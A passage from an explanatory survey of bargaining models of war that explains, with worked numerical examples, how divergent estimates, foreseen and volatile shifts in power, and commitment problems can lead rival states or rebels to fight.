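Rivals' estimates can also diverge because each side trusts new evidence too much. In *Are You Certain?*, a study of 44 Cold War crises, Schub argues that leaders and their advisers often exaggerate how precise their information is, especially when they leave senior diplomats out of the process or when the leaders have no combat experience. In the example, suppose q is 0.01 but each side thinks the variance of its errors is a tenth of its true value. Both will give new readings a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.10, and the typical gap will grow from 0.32 to 0.56 even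 though strength is no more volatile.

If rivals could see each other's estimates, their estimates would move closer together, as Aumann's result implies. If they shared honest estimates every year, each could work out the other's reading, and the gap between their estimates would close. When q is 1, their shared estimate would still typically be wrong by about 0.6, but a mistake they both make doesn't shrink the bargaining range. Real governments have reasons to exaggerate or hide their estimates, so they can't close the gap this easily.

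### Fast growth that everyone can forecast

Fast growth does not necessarily make estimates diverge. Suppose A's relative strength grows by 5 a year on top of its random steps, and both sides know this. Each side adds 5 to its estimate every year, so the gap between the estimates is the same as it would be without growth. In this example, only volatility makes the estimates diverge.

That changes if the rivals disagree about the rate of growth. Suppose q is 0.01, A expects its strength to grow by 0.2 a year, B expects it to grow by 0.1, and neither changes its forecast. The average gap then settles at (1 − K) ÷ K times the difference in their forecasts, which is about 0.95. A small disagreement about the trend widens the gap as much here as a hundredfold increase in volatility, because rivals who put little weight on new readings are slow to correct a bad forecast. Rapid growth is dangerous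 in this way when it is new, because neither side has much experience to help it judge how long the growth will last.

A shift that both sides foresee can cause a commitment problem instead, and uncertainty may make that problem less severe. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a doctoral dissertation, measures states' uncertainty at the time about future military power. Large expected shifts made states more likely to start wars, but this effect was weaker when the shifts were more uncertain. Unpredictable change could therefore make rivals disagree more about the current balance of power while giving them less reason to attack out of fear of later shifts.

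Uncertainty is also different from disagreement, since two governments can both be very unsure who would win and still have the same estimate. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who accounted for other countries that might join a war and concluded that greater uncertainty about the outcome makes conflict less likely. This finding is compatible with the worked example, where the danger comes from a gap between the estimates. Volatility can also lead to fighting even when rivals agree about their present strength, as in Taylor's model.

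### Turning points in relative power

Power cycle theory, which the political scientist Charles Doran developed from the 1960s onwards, links major wars to failed forecasts. In *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, Doran measures a state's relative power as its share of the leading states' total capabilities. This share rises whenever the state grows faster than the group as a whole, but the rise will eventually slow, stop and reverse, even if no country's growth rate changes.

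Suppose A has 40 units of capability, which grow by 4 percent a year. A small state, C, has 5 units and grows by 8 percent, and the other states together have 55 and grow by 3 percent. A's share peaks at nearly 42 percent after 21 years, then falls back to 40 percent by year 40. At the peak, A is still adding about 3.6 units a year and C only about 2. A's leaders could look at their growing economy and not notice that their relative power had stopped rising.

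Doran identifies four kinds of critical point in this cycle:

- the low point, where a state begins to rise
- the point where its rise starts to slow
- the peak
- the point where its decline starts to slow

Doran argues that leaders forecast by extending the recent trend in a straight line, which works well until a critical point, where the forecast suddenly fails. The further ahead a government has planned, the bigger its mistake. A rising state that had waited for more influence may discover that its best chance has passed, and a declining state may find that it can no longer support the role it is used to. Doran expects fear and overreaction to follow, and the risk of a major war to be greatest when several powers reach critical points at about the same time. He counts nine critical points among the leading powers in the 20 years after 1885.

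The main statistical evidence comes from *War and the Cycle of Relative Power* (Doran and Parsons 1980), which traced the relative capabilities of nine major powers from 1816 to 1975. These powers were likely to start more extensive wars at critical points, whether measured by duration, intensity or magnitude. Doran later added that the attacker tends to choose the state that is gaining relative power at its expense, as when Germany went to war with Russia in 1914.

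Critics have questioned both the dates and the history. Joshua Goldstein, in a passage in P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, points out that Doran and Parsons assume power rises and falls in a regular pattern and fit smooth curves to each country's data. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama, who used the same data to test a rival theory that wars happen when one state overtakes another, doubted that the critical points were reliable. Doran replied that an improved method had left nine of twelve disputed points within seven years of their original dates, and that new data explained the other three. His reply is only partly reassuring, because seven years is a long time in a theory that ties wars to particular moments. With nine countries and a few critical points each, moving a handful of dates could matter a lot.

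The historian Paul Kennedy argued that Germany was still rising before 1914 and that its leaders exaggerated the threat from Russia, which he called "an economic pygmy". Doran uses similar production data to argue that Germany's leaders were right to worry, because German output was still growing but Germany's share had already peaked on several indicators. The two scholars had decades of hindsight, yet they reached opposite conclusions because Kennedy looked at levels of output and Doran looked at trends in shares. It isn't surprising that governments at the time could disagree too.

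Power cycle theory is better at explaining why a government might suddenly change its mind than why two governments would disagree. If both noticed the same turning point at the same time, their estimates would move together and they could adjust the settlement. The theory explains diverging estimates only if one side notices first or the two sides read the evidence differently. It also depends on leaders assuming that past trends will continue in a straight line. In the example with A and C, anybody who knew the growth rates could have calculated the year of the peak. Doran cites the record of business-cycle forecasting as evidence that turning points can't be predicted in practice, but that argument relies on growth rates being unstable, so it is about volatility.

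### When a big shift makes the stronger side obvious

Change can also reduce disagreement, if it gives one side such a large lead that nobody can doubt who is stronger. Suppose A puts its relative strength at 0.5 and B puts it at −0.5, where zero means the sides are equal. On the logistic curve, a standard S-shaped way of turning a score into a probability, these estimates give A a 62 percent and a 38 percent chance of winning. If war costs each side 0.1, the difference of 0.24 exceeds the combined cost of 0.2 and rules out a deal. If A then surges ahead, so that A's estimate is 4.5 and B's is 3.5, the estimates are still one unit apart, but the probabilities are 99 and 97 percent. A deal is easy to find because the difference is now only about 0.02.

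Reed's *Information, Power, and War* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion with a bargaining model and data on conflicts. The gaps in what rivals know about each other are greatest when they are nearly equal in power, and this makes military conflict more likely. A state that rises from far behind its rival to far ahead must pass through near-equality, so its rise could increase disagreement for a time and later remove it.

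Other theories of bargaining imply that unequal rivals should create more uncertainty than equal ones. Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, tested this with a computer analysis of the language in 188 National Intelligence Estimates, formal assessments by American intelligence agencies. Analysts expressed at least as much uncertainty about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones. This fits Reed's account better than the other theories, although the wording of an assessment reflects how unsure analysts felt, which may differ from how wrong they were.

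Even when one side has a clear lead, rivals may still disagree or go to war. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, in *Changing capabilities, uncertainty, and the risk of war in crisis bargaining*, point out that a change in power affects both sides' behaviour and can create opposing incentives, so its effect on the risk of war is not obvious. Debs used a model to show that rivals who agree about who is stronger can still disagree about how long the stronger side would keep fighting. A lead also reduces disagreement only if the weaker side can see it. If A keeps a breakthrough secret, A's estimate of its own chances rises, but B's estimate does not change.

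## How a foreseen shift in power can cause war without disagreement

A commitment problem can lead to war even between rivals who agree exactly on how strong each is now and will be later. Whether war follows depends on how much the rising state can offer today to make up for promises its rival won't believe.

### A two-period example

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and both value tomorrow's prize as much as today's. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. If they fight today, the winner keeps both prizes. A, the rising state, makes the offers, and B can accept or fight. B has a 0.8 chance of winning today but only a 0.3 chance tomorrow. Both sides know all of this.

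If B fights today, it can expect

0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5

If B waits, A only has to match what B could get by fighting tomorrow, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Even if A hands over the whole of today's prize, peace therefore gives B at most

1 + 0.2 = 1.2

So B attacks. War is worth 0.3 to A, and the two sides share 1.8 instead of 2. Both would do better if B took 0.8 of each prize, which would give B 1.6 and A 0.4. But tomorrow A could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it wouldn't settle for 0.2. B would therefore be right not to rely on a promise from A to accept 0.2 tomorrow, even if A made it sincerely today.

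If B's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, fighting tomorrow would be worth 0.6 to B, so peace can give B as much as 1.6. A can then avoid war by offering B 0.9 of today's prize. War follows only if B's chance falls below 0.6. With no discounting, this matches a result in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) that war follows if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles, here from 0.2 to above 0.4.

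The problem arises because A can't hand over more than the whole of today's prize. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* compares this to a shortage of ready cash and says it gets worse in hard times. Suppose a recession cuts today's prize to 0.4 but leaves tomorrow's at 1. Even the small fall from 0.8 to 0.7 now leads to war, because fighting is worth 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.02 to B, while peace is worth at most 0.4 today plus 0.6 tomorrow, or 1.

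Sharing intelligence would not help these rivals, since they already know all they need to about each other. Powell thinks a foreseen shift in power explains some conflicts better than disagreement does. A quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and by then each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. In 1939 Britain moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. "I don't see any way of accommodating him," the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote a few days before the fighting started. In the standard models of disagreement, by contrast, a government that fully understood its rival would always prefer to satisfy it with concessions, however large.

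### Powell's general condition

Powell generalised this reasoning in 2006. M_A(t) is the most A can guarantee itself by fighting at time t, and M_B(t) is the same for B. V is the value today of everything there is to divide, now and in the future. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of next period's benefits, so δ = 0.95 means next period's benefits are worth 5 percent less than the same benefits today.

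A can offer B the whole of today's prize. It can also promise to share future prizes, but nobody will believe that A would accept less than M_A(t+1) once it can get that much by fighting. The most A can credibly offer is therefore V − δM_A(t+1). B fights if M_B(t) is larger than that. Rearranging gives Powell's condition for war:

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

War follows when the amount one side could secure by force grows, in a single period, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting.

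In the example, A's war value grows from 0.3 to 0.6 and the surplus is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the condition holds. The condition guarantees war, but war can also happen without it. If B's chance of winning falls to 0.5, A's war value grows by only 0.1, which is less than the surplus. B will still attack if A makes the offers, because peace then gives B at most 1.4. If B could make tomorrow's offer, it would keep 0.6 of tomorrow's prize, and peace would be possible. A rising state that insists on the best terms it can get can therefore cause a war that hurts it too.

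The size of the shift needed depends on how long the future is and how destructive war would be. Powell considers rivals who divide a prize in every period forever and care a lot about the future. If war destroys a fraction d of all the benefits, a permanent shift of Δ in the chance of winning causes war when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

A shift in power of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause war if fighting would destroy a tenth of everything, but no shift is large enough if it would destroy half.

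Powell later conceded that the condition seems to require a very large shift in power, which may cast doubt on it as an explanation of real wars. A declining state can offset some of the shift by spending more on its armed forces. Powell also thought it unclear what would cause such rapid shifts where political institutions are weak, and left open how much conflict the mechanism explains.

### Striking first and giving up ground

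Fearon described preventive war as one of three commitment problems. The other two come from the advantage of attacking first and from bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. Powell argues that a large, rapid shift in power causes all three.

Suppose two equal rivals each have a 0.65 chance of winning if they attack first and a 0.35 chance if the other does. War destroys a fifth of the prize. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to each side, and no division of the prize can give both of them 0.52. Although neither army is growing, a government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and its own chance of winning drops from 0.65 to 0.35. Powell treats this drop as a shift in power, just like one caused by a growing army.

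A concession can also shift power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. A state that gives up defensible land bargains from a weaker position next time, so it may fear that one concession will lead to many. In 1996 Fearon found that this fear isn't enough to cause war if each small piece of land changes the balance only slightly. The stronger side keeps taking pieces just small enough that its rival would rather give them up than fight.

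War can occur when a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, gives the state that gains it much more power. How large this jump in power must be to cause war depends on who makes the offers. If the state giving up land makes them, it keeps the benefits that war would have destroyed, which offsets some of its loss. The jump must then exceed d ÷ (1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of them, the jump must exceed 0.25. If the state demanding more land makes the offers and both states are patient enough, even a small jump can cause war.

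Powell also describes a mechanism that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a victor could stop paying. If the cost of war is less than the combined burden of staying armed, at least one side would rather fight. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely might "drive us to war".

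### Slow shifts that persist

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, which draws attention to sudden changes. But economic growth usually changes relative capability only slightly each year. Krainin (2015) extends the argument to shifts that take many periods and concludes that a relatively slow shift can cause preventive war if it lasts long enough.

Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 every year, with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, so the whole future is worth 20. War costs each side 1, and B's chance of winning is 0.8 today. War is worth 15 to B and 3 to A, so avoiding it leaves a surplus of 2. From now on, A's chance of winning rises by 3 percentage points a year.

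After one year A's war value is 3.6, worth 3.42 today. The increase of 0.42 is far below the surplus, so Powell's condition does not hold. But A can wait 14 years, until its chance of winning is 0.62, and then fight a war worth 11.4, or about 5.56 today. No credible deal that keeps the peace until then can leave A with less than this. B can therefore expect at most 20 − 5.56 = 14.44 from such a deal, which is less than the 15 it expects from war today. If A's growth stopped after two years, a peaceful deal would be possible.

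A declining state should therefore worry about how far the balance will move over the whole period that both governments care about, because a series of small steps can be as dangerous as one big step. Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after a delay. If everybody expects A to start growing in ten years, for example, B can enjoy good terms until then and attack just before its advantage disappears. So years of peace during a foreseen shift are weak evidence that the shift is harmless.

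Ordinary differences in growth rates may still be too small to cause war. Suppose A and B have equal economies, A's grows by 5 percent a year and B's by 2 percent, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. After 20 years A's chance will have risen from 0.5 to 0.64. In the example with δ = 0.95, A's value for war grows by less than 2 percent a year, while each year of delay discounts it by 5 percent, so A gains nothing by waiting to fight and a deal is possible. With δ = 0.99, the same growth rates rule out a lasting peace. Holding the prize forever is then worth 100 times holding it for one year, so a war that destroys one year's worth is a small loss by comparison. Whether such a gradual shift is dangerous therefore depends heavily on how patient governments are, which nobody can observe directly.

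Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives a reason to doubt that economic growth alone is enough to cause war. The Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to America's in the 1980s, but the United States never treated either country as a security threat. Both had chosen not to build powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons. A decision to arm could shift the balance of power much faster than growth does, and a rival may not be able to see it happening.

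### Bargaining over power itself

A can gain by making itself weaker, because this reduces the shift in power. In the two-period example, war leaves A with 0.3. Suppose A gave up enough weapons today that B's chance of winning tomorrow fell only to 0.6. B would then accept all of today's prize and half of tomorrow's, leaving A with 0.5.

Chadefaux asks why rising states don't always do this, and proves that war never happens in a two-period model if the rivals can freely divide the capabilities that determine who would win, however large the expected shift in power. Scrapping a battleship, for example, limits what a rising state can do later, which a promise to behave well can't credibly do.

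States have made such bargains. In the eighteenth century, France kept its navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, signed when American shipbuilding was alarming Britain, limited the fleets of five powers and involved the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which let Germany's economy grow while making it harder for either country to rearm unnoticed. Chadefaux suspects that many other cases leave no record, because a state that expects trouble may choose not to build up.

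These bargains can fail because some kinds of power are hard to hand over. A state can scrap ships but not its officers' experience or its scientists' knowledge. Other capabilities can't be divided. A country can't acquire half of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it becomes the side in danger.

Economic growth is harder still, because a productive economy is both a source of power and one of the reasons people want power. Chadefaux notes that China might not be willing to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. When the thing in dispute is also a source of power, differences in patience can also cause war. A rising state has to give up a lot now for a better position later. If it cares little about the future, it will refuse, and a declining state that cares a lot about the future may then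 fight. Fearon's result about thin slices of land assumed that both sides were equally patient.

If A disarms to reassure B, it also becomes weaker against a third country, C, and may lose more to C than it saves by avoiding war with B. Disarming can also endanger leaders at home. Many right-wing politicians and army officers in Japan saw the London naval agreement of 1930 as treason, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government signed it, was the target of an assassination attempt that year. Leaders also can't guarantee that their successors won't rebuild the fleet.

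### Borrowing against future income

If A will be rich tomorrow but needs to pay B today, it could borrow. In the two-period example, B wants 1.5 and A can credibly offer only 1.2. Suppose A borrows 0.3 from a bank and gives it to B along with today's prize. Tomorrow A takes 0.8, repays the 0.3 and keeps 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 it would get from war.

In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang work out when this is possible. They calculate that a rising state could borrow about nine times the value of this year's prize if the discount factor is 0.95, war costs half a year's prize, and the state has an even chance of winning after the shift. They conclude that credit would prevent some wars but not all.

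One obstacle is the interest rate. In the example, A would rather fight than borrow at more than about 67 percent. Actual rates are usually far lower, but the sums at stake may also be much larger relative to what the rising state can repay. Krainin and colleagues find that higher interest rates in the rest of the world make war more likely. They point to the Depression, when credit became scarce. American lending to Europe had already fallen from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929, and Germany depended on American loans to pay its war reparations.

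Lenders also worry that the rising state may not gain the power it expects. A bank that sees only a one-in-ten chance of repayment needs a promise of ten times the loan, before interest. For the same average shift in power, an unlikely but extreme shift is therefore harder to finance than a likely and moderate one. A nuclear weapons programme might be an example, because success would completely change the balance of power but is far from certain.

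Finally, lenders have to believe the borrower's promise to repay, even though its rival can't believe its promise to share. Krainin and colleagues assume that A repays its lenders whenever it can, since a default would cut it off from future credit. This is plausible if the lender is an outside bank. But if B is the lender, A's promise to repay is no more believable than its promise to share tomorrow's prize. Borrowing from a third country that a war might drag in doesn't solve the problem either, because that country's money is part of what the states could fight over. The scheme depends on rich lenders with no stake in the conflict, and these may be hardest to find when the largest powers are in dispute.

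### Keeping the prize less worth seizing

A rising state might also make an attack less rewarding. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, imagine a rising state whose trade barriers shrink the market the two sides compete over. Only the rising state can remove the barriers, and a war would leave them in place.

If A's barriers reduce each prize in the two-period example from 1 to 0.4, war today is worth only 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54 to B. If B keeps the peace, A will remove the barriers tomorrow, when it is strong enough not to fear an attack. B can then get up to 0.4 today and 0.2 tomorrow, a total of 0.6, so it doesn't attack. A gets 0.86 instead of the 0.3 it would get from war. But peace wastes more than war here, because the two sides together get only 1.4, while war would have left them 1.8.

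To work in this example, the barriers must at least halve the prize, and they must survive a war. If B could win and then remove them before tomorrow, attacking would be worth 1.02 and the barriers would no longer protect A. Liu and Wen also find that if war would do little damage and the rising state is already fairly strong, it may prefer to open its market at once and risk an attack. Once a country has opened its market, it may be unable to close it again, because businesses and officials come to depend on trade.

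Liu and Wen use the model to interpret relations between the United States and China, with a trade war in place of a military one. China kept substantial trade barriers until it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Trade then grew enormously, power shifted faster, and the United States began a trade war in 2018. This timing fits the model, but Liu and Wen also attribute the earlier calm to the Cold War, a slower shift in power and American hopes that China would become a democracy, so this single case can't show how much the barriers mattered.

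### How power transition theory differs

Long before these models, A. F. K. Organski linked major wars to unequal growth in his power transition theory, which he introduced in 1958 and developed with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In this theory, a dominant state leads an international order that suits it and its allies, but industrialisation lets other countries catch up. The danger of war is greatest when a challenger that dislikes the order reaches rough parity in power with the dominant state. When one side is far ahead, the weaker side would be foolish to attack and the stronger side has no need to.

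The commitment problem doesn't depend on parity. In the table, a war still costs each side 0.1 and A still makes the offers.

| B's chance today | B's chance tomorrow | Does A overtake B? | War today is worth | Peace is worth at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | No | 1.80 | 1.60 | War |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | Yes | 1.50 | 1.20 | War |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | No | 1.50 | 1.60 | Peace |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.35 | Peace |

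In the first row, B attacks even though it would still be much stronger than A tomorrow. In the last row, A overtakes B without a war because the shift is small.

The two theories also differ about who starts the war. In power transition theory, it is mainly the challenger, which wants to change an order that no longer reflects its strength. In the commitment models, the declining state has the motive to attack, and the rising state would rather wait. Dissatisfaction with the present terms also explains little in those models, since the rivals can renegotiate those terms if no further shift is coming.

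Krainin's result brings the theories closer together by showing that the decades-long changes that interested Organski can create a commitment problem, but it gives no reason to think parity is especially dangerous. Reed's finding that rivals know least about each other when they are nearly equal could explain a danger near parity, but that danger would come from disagreement. To find out whether foreseen shifts cause wars, researchers need to know what leaders expected, and *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a measure of the power each state actually had doesn't show those expectations.

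## What happens when future strength is volatile

In the preventive wars described so far, both sides knew how their relative capability would change. Governments usually have to guess. A rebel group may or may not find a foreign sponsor, and a weapons programme may succeed next year or never. Taylor's model of a government and a rebel group implies that this volatility makes war more likely, at least once the possible changes are large enough. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub, 2017) concludes that states that must estimate future shifts fight less often than models with known shifts predict. Much of the difference between the two results comes from whether the rivals can revise an agreement after their strength changes.

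### When the terms can't change

In Taylor's model, the government offers the rebels a share of resources worth 1 in total. A random shock that both sides observe then changes the rebels' strength. Either side can then fight for all the resources, but war destroys part of them and the winner gets only what is left.

If g is the government's arms, r is the rebels' arms and s is the shock, then

rebels' chance of winning = e^(r + s) ÷ (e^g + e^(r + s))

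The rebels' odds of winning (their chance divided by the government's) are therefore e^(r + s − g). If the two sides have equal arms, the odds are e^s.

Suppose arms are equal, the government offers an even split, and a war would leave 80 percent of the resources. The rebels will fight if 0.8 times their chance of winning is more than 0.5, so their chance must be above 0.625. That means odds of 5 to 3, which they reach when s is the natural logarithm of 5/3, or about 0.51. The government will fight if the odds favour it by more than 5 to 3, which happens when s is below −0.51. Peace survives any shock between those limits. (The rebels' condition in Taylor's first proposition is missing a minus sign, but the proof includes it and gives the same limits.)

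If larger shocks are possible in both directions, no other split guarantees peace either. Offering the rebels 0.55 would keep them peaceful after shocks of up to 0.79, but it would leave the government with only 0.45, and the government would fight after any shock below −0.25.

A split is safe against every shock only if it gives each side at least 0.8 times its chance of winning in its own best case. If those two chances add up to more than 1.25, no split can do this. The arithmetic is the same as for mutual optimism, although here neither side is mistaken. The rebels' best case and the government's best case can't both happen, but the government has to make its offer before anybody knows which way the shock will go.

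The largest shock for which peace can be guaranteed depends on how destructive war is. If war would leave 90 percent of the resources, equal rivals can guarantee peace only for shocks of up to 0.22. If it would destroy more than half, some split is safe for shocks of any size. Taylor also finds that peace is hardest to guarantee between equals. A government that is ahead by 2 in arms has an 88 percent chance of winning before the shock. A safe split then exists for shocks of up to about 1.12, since even a shock of that size in the rebels' favor would leave them likely to lose.

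War can be unlikely even when no split is safe, because even a tiny chance of an extreme shock rules out a guarantee of peace. For example, if every shock between −0.55 and 0.55 is equally likely, an even split between equal rivals fails only 7 percent of the time.

### Why the offer rises and then falls

To guarantee peace, the government must offer the rebels as much as they could expect from war after their best possible shock, so greater volatility requires a bigger offer. When the two sides are equally armed, the smallest offer that guarantees peace rises from 0.40 without shocks to 0.50 when shocks can reach 0.51.

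But the government may prefer to take a risk. The table shows its best offer when it is ahead by 2 in arms, war destroys 20 percent of the resources, and all shocks up to the maximum in either direction are equally likely.

| Largest possible shock | Smallest safe offer | Offer the government makes | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
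| 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 11% |
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 21% |

Suppose the government cuts a safe offer by 0.01. It keeps that 0.01 if there is peace, but the rebels will now fight after the largest shocks. When the range of possible shocks is narrow, these make up a large share of the range and the cut isn't worth the risk, but they become less likely as the range widens. In this example, the government starts to gamble once shocks can exceed 0.73. Taylor shows that beyond this point, more volatility lowers the offer and raises the chance of war. A state that doesn't know its rival's costs faces a similar risk-return trade-off, but here the government is betting on a future event.

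Moderate volatility helps the rebels. In the table, their share rises from 0.10 to 0.18 without a war, even though they are no stronger before the shock. Taylor infers that weak groups have a reason to keep their strength unpredictable, and suggests the same could be true of weak states negotiating over nuclear weapons.

Taylor recommends reducing uncertainty through monitoring, such as the inspections in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. This doesn't quite follow from the model, where both sides already see every shock, so inspectors who only reported what they saw would change nothing. To make peace safer, an agreement would have to limit how much the rebels' strength could change, for example by capping their weapons or cutting off a foreign supplier.

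### When rivals can renegotiate

The wars in Taylor's model happen because the two sides can't make a new deal after the shock. Suppose they have equal arms and an even split, and then a shock of 1 raises the rebels' chance of winning to 73 percent. War is now worth 0.58 to the rebels and 0.22 to the government. Both would do better than war under any new split that gives the rebels between 0.58 and 0.78.

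Taylor defends ruling this out for countries where violence is the only way to change who gets what, and for wars in which talks are very hard to arrange. The Nigerian Civil War killed two million people over three years without a ceasefire, despite international efforts to arrange one. The assumption fits less well when two governments talk regularly.

Even if rivals can renegotiate, a foreseen shift can still cause a commitment problem. In the two-period example from the previous section, A made the offers and each side's cost of war was 0.1. B had a 0.8 chance of winning today, so war today was worth 1.5 to B. Now suppose B's chance of winning tomorrow is uncertain, and the two sides bargain again once they know it.

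| B's chance of winning tomorrow | Average | Peace is worth at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for certain | 0.7 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.5 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.7 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 1.4 | War |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.5 | 1.4 | War |

If leaders care only about average outcomes, volatility doesn't affect whether B attacks. B attacks when the average fall in its chance of winning is large enough.

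The second row shows how much renegotiation can matter. If the rivals had to choose tomorrow's split today, B would need 0.8 of the prize to refrain from fighting if its chance of winning turned out to be 0.9, and A would need 0.4 if B's chance turned out to be 0.5. No split could provide both, so there would be some risk of war. In the last row, the chance to renegotiate doesn't prevent war, because B fears the terms it will get tomorrow.

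### Guessing whether a shift will last

People often call a sudden gain in strength a window of opportunity, in which a state should attack before its advantage disappears. Suppose B's chance of winning has just jumped from 0.55 to 0.8. If everyone knows it will fall back to 0.55 tomorrow, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 to B. War is worth 1.5, so B attacks.

The states in *Peaceful Uncertainty* don't know what will happen to a gain in strength. They estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities, and keep updating those estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know how power will shift, and a sudden advantage threatens peace less.

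In the example, if B thinks its gain is as likely to last as to vanish, it expects its chance of winning tomorrow to average 0.675. Peace is then worth up to 1.575, so B has no reason to attack. B has less to fear from waiting because its advantage might survive.

Uncertainty could also lead B to attack. If B's past gains have usually faded, B could mistakenly expect a permanent gain to fade too, and attack before it does. The peaceful result therefore depends on uncertainty leading governments to expect smaller shifts in power. This seems most plausible when a shock has few precedents, because B then has little evidence that its advantage will fade quickly.

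Bas and Schub tested their model on power shifts and wars between states and found support for it. This fits the dissertation finding that uncertainty weakens the link between large expected shifts and war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* used forecasts of future power as a proxy for leaders' expectations and found that a state was more likely to be attacked when its expected chance of winning a future war rose. All three studies concern wars between states, so they are only weak evidence about rebels who can't renegotiate with their government.

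### New weapons that may spread

The date of a shift can be uncertain even when its direction is clear. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model two states that divide a prize in every period and can revise the split as they go. A has a new weapon and B doesn't. In each period there is some chance, h, that B will acquire it, which would permanently reduce A's chance of winning from p by an amount Δ. The winner of a war keeps the prize forever, and both sides pay their costs, c_A and c_B, in every period from then on. With a discount factor of δ, A attacks if

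h × [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (Δ − c_A − c_B) > 1 − (p − c_A)

The left side is what A can expect to lose by waiting one more period. The right side is what A gives up by fighting now, since B would let A have the whole prize this period.

Suppose A's chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, each side's cost is 0.05, and δ is 0.9. The condition becomes

h × 9 × 0.3 > 0.25

so A attacks if B has more than about a 9 percent chance of getting the weapon each year. If A's chance of winning would fall only to 0.6, h would have to be above 28 percent. If it would fall by 0.1 or less, A would never attack, because the shift would be no larger than the total cost of war.

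Uncertain timing can therefore prevent war even when a large shift in power is likely in the long run. If h is 5 percent, A never attacks, even though B has a 64 percent chance of getting the weapon within 20 years. If A knew exactly when B would succeed, it would attack just beforehand.

Bas and Coe also consider a programme that becomes more likely to succeed as it advances. Suppose h, the chance that B's programme succeeds in a given year, starts at 2 percent and rises by one percentage point a year. A prefers to put off the costs of war for eight years and attacks in the ninth, when h reaches 10 percent. But by then there is a 37 percent chance that B already has the weapon. So a government may tolerate a rival's programme because it expects to have time to stop it, and then find that it has waited too long.

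Bas and Coe think this partly explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. The Soviets first tested a bomb in 1949, much earlier than American leaders had expected. A state can also make the opposite mistake and start a war to prevent a shift that would never have happened.

According to Bas and Coe, war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting. A loses something in every year that the new balance lasts, so it has less reason to fight over a weapon that will soon be obsolete. Like A, B in the earlier example had more reason to attack when it expected a bigger and longer-lasting loss. But A fears a shift that hasn't happened yet, while B had already gained from one and feared losing that gain, so B was less likely to attack if the gain might last.

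### When either side could get ahead

Volatility has a different effect when nobody has the new weapon yet. Bas and Coe calculate the expected shift by multiplying each possible change in the balance by its probability. Suppose A and B are equal, each has a 10 percent chance of getting the weapon next year, and having it alone would raise either side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. If both get it, they remain equal. Each side then has a 9 percent chance of being the only one with the weapon, so the expected shift is

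0.09 × 0.3 − 0.09 × 0.3 = 0

In Bas and Coe's model, neither side attacks at this stage if the expected shift is zero, however powerful the weapon is. Either might attack if one side were much more likely than the other to get the weapon. If A had a 2 percent chance of getting it and B had a 20 percent chance, the expected shift against A would be about 5 percentage points in a single year. Bas and Coe argue that war at this stage is also less likely when states can't predict what the next important technology will be.

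An even race may only delay the danger of war. With the same costs and discount factor as before, whichever side gets the weapon first will attack if its rival has more than a 14 percent chance per year of catching up. Catching up may be easier than being first, because the rival now knows that the weapon works and can try to steal it. In a lopsided race, the prospect of this later war also makes the period before either side has the weapon more dangerous, because the side that expects to fall behind has less to gain from keeping the peace.

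Bas and Coe see this pattern in the Musket Wars among Māori tribes in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. The tribes could not predict when or where a European ship would arrive with guns to trade. At first, tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that they attacked preventively, because the next ship might arm their rivals.

### Leaders who don't notice the uncertainty

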